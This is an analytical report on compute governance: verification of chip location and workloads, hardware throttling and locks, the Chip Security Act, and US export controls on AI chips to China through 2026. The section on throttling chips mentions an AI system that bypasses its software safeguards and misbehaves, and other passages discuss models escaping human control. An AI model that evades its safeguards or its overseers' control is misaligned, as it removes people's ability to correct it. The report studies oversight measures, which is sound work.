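Developers can also build models in ways that keep them under a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, describe four: improving an existing model with a little more training, transferring abilities from a larger model (distillation), enlarging a model after its first training run, and using more compute at inference. California partly addresses the first by counting later training towards the total. New York's legislature tried to partly address the second in a bill it passed in June 2025, which covered some models distilled from frontier models, regardless of their own training compute.

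Whatever the threshold, regulators mostly have to rely on what developers report. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check a reported FLOP count or detect an unreported training run.

### Checking where a chip is

To check such reports, a government would first need to know where the chips are. It could keep a register that gives each advanced chip a unique number and records every sale, which is feasible because few factories make them. But a register holds only what owners declare, so the government would also want a way to get information directly from the chips.

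The method that researchers favour measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number over the internet.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied, and notes the time the reply took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance: half the delay multiplied by the speed of light.
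5. Several servers in different places repeat the test, and the chip must lie where their circles overlap.

Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip 5 milliseconds after contacting it. The chip can be at most 750 kilometres from the server. If someone had moved it to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would have taken at least 17 milliseconds.

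The location test cannot prove that a chip was smuggled, because although a fast reply proves that the chip is near, a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. The test is also less useful close to a border, where a few dozen kilometres matter. It does not identify who is using the chip remotely, so regulators also consider identity checks on cloud customers.

Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari relies on here, estimated that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and that the system would cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure area that could hold the key. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A version that could withstand an owner determined to tamper with the hardware still needs research.

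### Checking what a chip does

Cloud companies already know a good deal about their customers' work without reading its contents. For billing, they record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. A large training run shows up as thousands of linked chips working steadily for weeks.

Software can sort such records automatically. In one set of tests, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs flagged as training could be false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are training runs, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other jobs. It would find 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Researchers also haven't systematically tested how well classifiers work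 when customers try to disguise their jobs.

Outside the cloud, a government can check electricity use. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example would draw 41 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a climate simulation can produce similar meter readings, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise false alarms. Smaller runs are harder to detect. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

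A developer might be willing to prove its total compute without revealing its model, and the secure areas in newer chips are designed for roughly this purpose. They can run code that even the chip's owner can't alter and sign a statement about what ran. But the implementations Ansari reviewed worked on one chip at a time, and a frontier run needs thousands. In another approach, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and an inspector later repeats a few stretches of the training to see whether the results match. Nobody has yet made this approach both secure and efficient at frontier scale.

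### Limits built into the hardware

The most ambitious checks would build enforcement into the chip. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by an owner who wants a lower reading. One proposal would add a separate "guarantee processor", sealed in a tamper-proof case, through which all of the chip's data must pass. Another would spread thousands of locks across the chip, each of which stops working when its digital licence expires. At about 40,000 transistors per lock, 10,000 locks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, although Ansari suspects properly protected locks would need to be bigger.

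Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms. The table gives the ratings for the main ones, with the assumption on which each most depends.

| Check | Readiness, April 2026 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Ready | Developers rent their chips and don't spread the work among many providers |
| Power monitoring | Ready for finding large sites, near-term for identifying AI | Other signals can separate AI from other heavy computing |
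| Automatic sorting of workloads | Ready with cooperative customers, otherwise near-term | Customers don't disguise their work |
| On-site inspection | Ready | The host admits inspectors, and there are enough of them |
| Chip register | Near-term | A few manufacturers make all advanced chips, and owners report resales |
| Location by reply time | Near-term in software, research needed for tamper-resistant hardware | The chip's key stays secret and the landmark servers are honest |
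| Signed statements from secure areas | Research needed | The method can cover thousands of chips at once |
| Counting operations on the chip | Research needed | The owner can't alter the counter |
| Expiring licences and off-switches | Research needed | Buyers' governments accept that someone else can disable their chips |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | Every party responds in time, and all agree who holds the keys |

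These are one engineer's judgements based on published work, so classified projects could be further along. Still, it is fairly clear that a government can use existing mechanisms to supervise companies on its own territory. A treaty between rivals would depend largely on mechanisms that don't exist yet, because neither side would trust the other's records.

Those mechanisms would also take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. During those five and a half to eight years, distributed training may improve and chip-making may spread to more countries. Ansari advises governments to pay for the research now, but not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded.

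How well a chip must be protected depends on who might tamper with it. Ansari thinks existing protections, properly used, could stop most companies from cheating through software. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on any single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore suggests the standard used by nuclear inspectors, that tampering should leave evidence. The bigger worry is that a state might plant a flaw during design or manufacture that every chip in the batch would share.

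### Chips that slow down on command

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026), by a Princeton University team, sets out designs for chips that run normally until someone orders them to slow down, without shutting off. The team intends this as a safety measure, because export controls keep chips from untrusted buyers but do not help a trusted owner whose own AI system starts to misbehave, perhaps after bypassing its software safeguards.

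The designs restrict the chip's memory instead of its arithmetic. A chip keeps data it will soon need in a small, fast store called a cache, and if the cache is smaller or responds more slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, cutting the cache to an eighth of its normal size made the chip about 80% slower at reading a user's prompt but hardly affected writing the answer. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond cut writing speed by 80%, with almost no effect on reading. An operator could therefore choose which kind of work to slow, and by how much.

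The extra circuitry is tiny, and in simulation the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second, but nobody has built the chip. The design also assumes that no attacker can alter the chip's internal circuits. Ansari's survey gives some reason to doubt this when the attacker is a state.

Ma and Forzani leave open how anyone would know when to slow the chip. They suggest a detector on the chip, which would require a much better understanding of how models work, or a signed command from an outside authority. Cutting the chip's speed by 80% would also only delay a task, so that an hour's work would take five hours. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time and can intervene.

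### The Chip Security Act

The American bill on chip location has a narrower purpose. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a version in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) says eight House members introduced another that month in response to reports of smuggling into China. Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) also offered exporters something in return, arguing that if the government could find smuggled chips, it could relax some export controls and let partner countries receive larger shipments.

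The most detailed recent wording is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June for the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, exported data-centre AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether anyone has diverted them. The Commerce Department could accept regular on-site audits, statements from a trusted American operator that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks based on how long a chip takes to reply, so the mechanism need not be in the chip itself.

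The amendment doesn't direct the department to require off-switches, features that disable a chip outside an approved area, or physical changes to hardware for checking location, or to apply any of the rules to chips inside the United States. An American company could train even the most dangerous model on chips the bill doesn't cover, so the bill's purpose is national security rather than safety. The bill also reflects economic concerns, since the department could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too much and foreign alternatives were plentiful.

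Chip companies have disputed whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the checks were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, but Foster's account agrees with Ansari's rating of the software method.

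Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, argues by contrast in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. "Periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, Rehman notes, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors came. Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which under the June wording would give the department two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them.

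The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. Semafor reported that it still had opponents in the White House in August. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed in early December to attach it and two other chip export bills to the defence bill.

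Negotiators released the defence bill's text on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), though negotiators may have changed the act's June wording. On 9 December the bill was before the House Rules Committee, and both chambers had yet to hold final votes. If the bill becomes law in December and keeps the June deadlines, exporters will have to meet the first requirements by December 2027.

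## Export controls on AI chips and the reasons given for them

The Chip Security Act would help enforce export controls that BIS has rewritten several times since October 2022. In that time, American officials have changed who may buy advanced AI chips, and their reasons have changed even more. At first they tried to keep the chips from China's armed forces. By January 2026 they were allowing some sales to China and defending them partly as good for American jobs.

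### October 2022: China's armed forces

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created 3A090, an export control entry for advanced chips, and a matching entry for computers that contain them. Sending such a chip to China, or transferring one within China, now required a licence, and BIS would deny most applications by default.

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only exports from the United States would have achieved little. BIS therefore used a "foreign direct product" rule. Chip designers and factories depend on American software and equipment, and the United States claims authority over certain chips made with them, wherever the factory is. A Taiwanese factory therefore needs an American licence to ship those chips to China. BIS also restricted chip-making equipment, goods for Chinese supercomputers,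 and the help Americans could give China's most advanced chip factories.

BIS explained that China was using advanced computing to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making", to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. The military reasons clearly concern national security, since they would not apply if the buyer were a trusted ally. Surveillance is harder to classify because the victims are mostly Chinese. But this concern also depends on who holds the chips, so the same test makes it a national security reason, although officials would call it foreign policy.

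BIS pointed out that its existing controls on Americans who help foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if they knew what the help was for. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, made that harder to know. BIS was writing about chip factories, but a seller of finished chips has the same problem, so a ban on sales to the Chinese armed forces alone may not be enough.

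BIS explained the rule almost two months before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before the Bletchley summit. It mentioned AI only as a tool for armies and police, and didn't discuss models that might help a terrorist or escape human control. The original case for restricting chips was therefore not based on the frontier risks that governments later described.

### October 2023: closing the gaps

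The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links, kept most of the arithmetic speed, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-link condition. It also began counting computing power per unit of chip area, so that buyers couldn't get the same result by combining many smaller chips.

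BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operated. Its main reason was still military. China was using chips to develop AI models with the aim of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies", according to a passage quoted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide to the controls by the law firm Gibson Dunn. BIS issued these changes about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, where the British hosts focused on non-state actors and loss of control.

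### The Framework for AI Diffusion

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, with exceptions for buyers it trusted. It did so because Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries that the existing controls did not cover. Gibson Dunn sorts the countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
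|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the UK | Almost unrestricted | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Allowances, with more for approved data centres | Presumption of denial, except for Tier 1 companies with secure storage |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau | Presumption of denial for data-centre chips | Presumption of denial |

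A company's headquarters mattered as well as its location, so a Chinese firm's office in Germany didn't get German treatment.

BIS set the Tier 2 allowances in total processing performance, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) converted them to numbers of advanced GPUs. A single buyer could import about 1,700 a year without a licence, an exemption meant for buyers such as universities and hospitals. Beyond that, each country could receive about 50,000 between 2025 and 2027. This country allowance doubled if the government signed an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with America's.

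Companies that wanted more could apply to BIS for advance approval as "validated end users". A company from Tier 2 could then buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years for data centres in a named country. A company from Tier 1 could get a single approval for data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1 and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

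These allowances were too large to prevent frontier training in Tier 2. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is more than four and a half years with 1,700 chips, 58 days with 50,000, and nine days with 320,000. BIS aimed instead to delay frontier training across most of the world. According to Gibson Dunn, it set the company caps so that each cluster would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need.

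#### Security conditions

An approved company from Tier 2 had to satisfy BIS about who owned the data centre, how it protected the building and its networks, where its equipment came from and whom it employed. It had to document all this and submit to audits. BIS also wanted to stop customers from China and other Tier 3 countries from renting the chips to train advanced models, and it returned to this gap in a November 2026 rule.

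These conditions gave Tier 2 governments and companies a reason to adopt American security rules and American technology together. This was partly intentional, as the White House wrote that it was essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails".

#### The control on model weights

BIS also placed controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. No known model had been trained with that much compute when the rule came out.

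The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over such weights even if a foreign company had trained them abroad, provided the chips came under American export rules. The control also covered versions modified by further training, according to the bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). For example, an Indian company that trained a large closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil. The law firm Gibson Dunn called the scope "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it.

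BIS exempted two kinds of model from the control. Anyone could still publish an open-weight model, however much compute had gone into it. A closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open one, even if it exceeded the threshold. There is a good argument for the second exemption, because restricting a weaker model achieves little when a stronger one is free to download. But it made the control depend on how closed models compared with open ones, regardless of how dangerous either were.

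#### The risks it named

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is the first of these rules to use the frontier risks discussed at the summits. In it, officials warned that advanced models could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction. For instance, a model trained on chemical or biological data might give an amateur protocols and help troubleshoot them. Officials also named powerful cyberattacks, military and intelligence uses, and mass surveillance.

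In an earlier draft of the rule, government experts agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations would "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities, according to the text quoted in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked*. In the corresponding sentence of the published rule, the experts expected the risks to grow "as the capabilities of these models continue to improve", with no number given. The published wording is easier to defend, but it gives less support for setting the threshold at 10^26.

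The rule's opening account of the risks does not mention loss of control, and neither does the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The same administration's executive order of October 2023 had included the risk of models evading human control. The omission makes sense in an export rule, because a system that escapes its developers is no less dangerous in the United States than abroad.

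The Framework didn't treat the risk of AI helping amateurs build weapons as a general safety problem, even though American models would pose the same risk. American developers could train whatever they liked at home, and 18 partners faced almost no limits. Amateurs could still download any open-weight model, and those abroad could use a closed model over the internet without receiving its weights. The requirement to guard exported weights against theft came closest to a safety measure, but it didn't apply to weights that stayed in the United States. As written, the rule mainly protected against rival states, which would benefit far more than a lone amateur from tens of thousands of chips.

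### Why the next administration withdrew it

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Gibson Dunn had expected much of the Framework to survive because it fit the new administration's stated aim of closing loopholes in export controls.

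BIS objected that the Framework would stifle American innovation, burden companies with new requirements, and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The complaint about status had some merit, because 17 of the EU's 27 members and several NATO allies were outside Tier 1.

The objections about innovation and red tape are economic, and the one about allies is diplomatic. An official could hold all three and still accept all of the Framework's claims about weapons and cyberattacks. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that the new administration thought those risks weren't real, and its own AI Action Plan repeated many of them two months later.

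### January 2026: selling the H200 to China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. BIS wrote the policy into its rules the following month by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States. The change covers chips within set limits on processing performance and memory speed, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

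Under case-by-case review, BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). By comparison, the Diffusion Framework would have given Switzerland a basic allowance of 50,000 chips over three years. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

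#### The cap and the customer checks

An exporter can send China at most half as much of a given chip as it has sold for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts by total processing performance, counting from the day the chip first went on sale. If American customers have bought a million H200s, the exporter can send China up to 500,000. The cap rises with American purchases, so it sets no fixed limit on how many chips China may eventually own.

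The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its customers. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and confirm that nobody will use the chips for military purposes or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to pass model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application. Read literally, this promise would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open-weight model trained on H200s, although the 2025 Framework did not restrict open publication.

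#### The 25% payment

The BIS rule doesn't include the payment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the administration instead raised tariffs at the same time on imported chips with the same performance thresholds. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, and an American laboratory has to test a sample of every shipment first. The chips therefore enter the United States, where the government can charge a tariff, before they go on to China. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips are routed through the United States and taxed as imports.

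#### How the terms fit the earlier reasons

The confirmation about military use is difficult to reconcile with BIS's argument in 2022 that military-civil fusion made it hard to tell what a Chinese customer would do with American technology. In 2026, BIS relied on the exporter to find out. It says it will routinely check the accuracy of the certifications, but it doesn't explain what has made Chinese end uses easier to determine.

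The cap, set as a ratio to American purchases, better fits the concern that China might overtake the United States. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. A ratio makes much less sense as a safeguard against AI helping amateurs build weapons. One allowance of 100,000 H200s, a chip about as fast at arithmetic as the H100, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in roughly a month, however many chips Americans had bought.

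The payment of a quarter of each chip's price to the US Treasury doesn't fit any of the earlier reasons for the controls. A higher price may put off some buyers, but the payment doesn't change what a chip can do in a Chinese data centre. It also gives the government a financial interest in approving licences, even though the licensing agency is supposed to refuse dangerous ones.

### Sorting the official reasons

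| Date | Official reason | Given by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China's "military modernization", including nuclear weapons | BIS | National security |
| October 2022 | Surveillance "without regard for basic human rights" | BIS | National security, loosely |
| October 2023 | China's aim of overtaking American military capabilities | BIS, quoted by Gibson Dunn | National security |
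| January 2025 | Weapons help for "non-experts" | BIS | Safety in its wording, national security in its effect |
| January 2025 | AI on "American rails" | White House | Economic and national security |
| May 2025 | Innovation and regulatory burden | BIS | Economic |
| May 2025 | Relations with countries in Tier 2 | BIS | Diplomatic, so closest to national security |
| January 2026 | "Technological superiority" | BIS | Economic and national security |
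| January 2026 | No delay to American orders | BIS | Economic |

None of the reasons in the table led to a control that would have applied equally to a dangerous American model, partly because export controls cover only what crosses a border.

Officials mix commercial and security reasons for chip controls partly because the law does. The Export Control Reform Act states that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, as BIS noted in the Diffusion rule. Because the statute treats an industrial lead as a security interest, BIS can properly describe a guarantee of chips for American customers as "national security". Officials also have a practical reason to use the label. BIS exempted the January 2026 rule from a presidential order on cutting regulation because the rule's main direct benefit was national security.

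### The case for sales

Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Kessler's phrase reflects an argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on the United States. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their software for Nvidia's tools, which makes it costly to switch. Each sale also takes revenue from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and helps pay for the next American chip. As long as China relies on American hardware, Washington can threaten to cut it off. The United States keeps the best chips for itself, so China remains in second place even as it buys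 American hardware.

The argument holds only if China keeps buying the chips, which it mostly hasn't done. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS posted the rule, reported that David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, thought China was "rejecting" the H200. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

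China had introduced its own import licences. Its first approvals went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China altogether, despite having American approval, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026).

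Years of American controls may well have taught China not to rely on American chips, as supporters of sales could reply. That is an argument for having sold chips earlier, but it gives little reason to think that offering them now will restore the dependence. The threat of a cut-off is also weaker now that Chinese buyers have lived through one.

### The case against, and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Opponents of selling advanced chips to China mostly repeat the reasons given in 2022. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, said that selling the best chips to China would "help our enemy", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). In September, leading Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the controls while he was meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

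These opponents' strongest point is that a chip can start training models for a Chinese military contractor as soon as someone plugs it in, while the benefits of dependence come years later, if at all. They could also argue from safety, but they make little use of that argument. Each additional developer that can train at the frontier is one more that an international agreement on dangerous training would have to cover.

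Banks claimed that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips, but IANS reports that in the survey he cited, 57% supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips and 36% opposed them. In the same survey, 64% said the priority for chip trade policy should be preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred letting American firms sell abroad.

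The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks leads in the Senate, would forbid companies to sell chips on a par with Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and certain other countries. The ban would last 18 months or longer, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, so such a ban would probably leave H200 sales to BIS's discretion. The ban would mainly turn the upper limit in the January 2026 rule into law. BIS can change its own review policy quickly, as it did in January, but it couldn't lift a ban imposed by Congress.

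Similar bills have failed before. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got the GAIN AI Act dropped from the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. A few weeks later, BIS adopted a version of this requirement as a condition for selling the H200.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has got further. Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Support grew after 3 December, when senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. As of 9 December 2026, the act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, alongside the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making equipment. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days.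 If the 18 months start when the bill becomes law, the ban would last until at least mid-2028.

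## Controls on computing power rented from abroad

Even a complete ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would not stop a Chinese company from renting them in another country's data centre and using them over the internet, which is known as remote access. Until November 2026, American export controls mostly did not restrict such rentals.

### Why renting escaped the controls

In January 2009 BIS took the position that its export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In its view, an export took place when hardware or software code went abroad, and a customer who sends data to a distant computer and gets back an answer receives neither. BIS took this position years before anyone rented thousands of chips to train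 a language model.

The changes of October 2023 already covered chip sales to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries abroad. The regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in a third country, so the Bureau of Industry and Security had clearly considered data centres abroad. But the changes did not address computing power that Chinese companies rented there from others.

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, some companies were unsure whether the older rule on ownership still applied, as the legal analysis *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains. A year later, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a licence was required. Nobody outside government knows how many chips Chinese companies acquired abroad in the meantime.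 The guidance did not make data centres stop using those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

A hypothetical example shows how the gap worked. An American server maker sells 4,000 H100-class chips to a Malaysian company, which installs them in its data centre in Johor. The Malaysian company rents 2,000 of them to a Singaporean software company whose parent is an AI developer headquartered in Shanghai.

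At the start of November 2026, BIS wasn't enforcing the Diffusion Framework, the only rule that required an American licence for Malaysia. No other licence requirement applied to this chain, because the buyer wasn't Chinese and the rental wasn't an export. If the software company had tried to buy the 2,000 chips, the seller would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused. The developer in Shanghai could have trained the same model whether the chips were rented or bought.

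### Earlier attempts to check the customer

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring companies that rent out large amounts of compute to identify their customers, as banks must before opening an account. They gave a safety reason, public oversight of frontier AI development, and a national security reason, closing loopholes in export controls.

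Egan and Heim also argued that governments have better control over chips that are rented out than over chips that are sold. A sold chip is hard to get back, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and can cut the customer off at any time. On this view, the best response to the gap is to supervise rentals, because a total ban would give up that control.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal was mainly meant to let the government see who was using these services and for what, although the department could also have restricted particular customers or countries. It was still unfinished a year later, when President Trump revoked the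 executive order behind its AI reporting duty. It would not have covered the Johor data centre in the example, because that data centre is Malaysian and resells nothing from an American cloud company.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that relying on cloud companies is practical. It says they could keep AI systems secure, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. They could do much of this with the usage records they already have.

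The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 addressed rental partly by controlling the export of the finished model. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud provider in some cases risked aiding and abetting an export violation, so it was supposed to ask whether its customer meant to export the model. BIS never enforced this either. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales a year later, it required Chinese buyers to screen their remote users, but that did not address data centres in other countries.

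The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, is meant to close the gap by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to listed items much as it controls their export. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, despite its statements in 2009 and 2014. The act is not one of the three chip bills that negotiators put into the defence bill in December.

### What the November 2026 rule controls

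The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule without the act in place. It announced the rule on 15 November, filed the text the next day and put it into effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

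The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), bases the licence requirement for chips on who will use them, and still doesn't treat renting as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau reviews applications case by case.

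In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't escape the rule by avoiding the question.

#### How much compute is significant

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000.

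12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At the 40% average speed assumed earlier, 750 chips could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The control therefore starts well below the frontier. It covers inference as well as training because it is based on the capacity a customer can use at one time, regardless of what the job is or how long it lasts.

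BIS adds together the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips between them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

#### Chips that have already been delivered

The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers. Export law counts a new use or a new user within the same country as a "transfer", which can need a licence just as a shipment can. If the Johor data centre installs its chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents 2,000 of them to the Singaporean company, the data centre has to apply for a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale.

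Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

American export rules normally don't cover a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS also removed that exception here, so a server assembled in Taiwan around an American chip is still covered.

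#### Due diligence

Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. The licence requirement is narrower and depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company whose Chinese founders have moved its headquarters to Singapore is therefore a difficult case. A provider would have to investigate the founders' stake but might find that no licence was needed.

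BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. It reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

#### Five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

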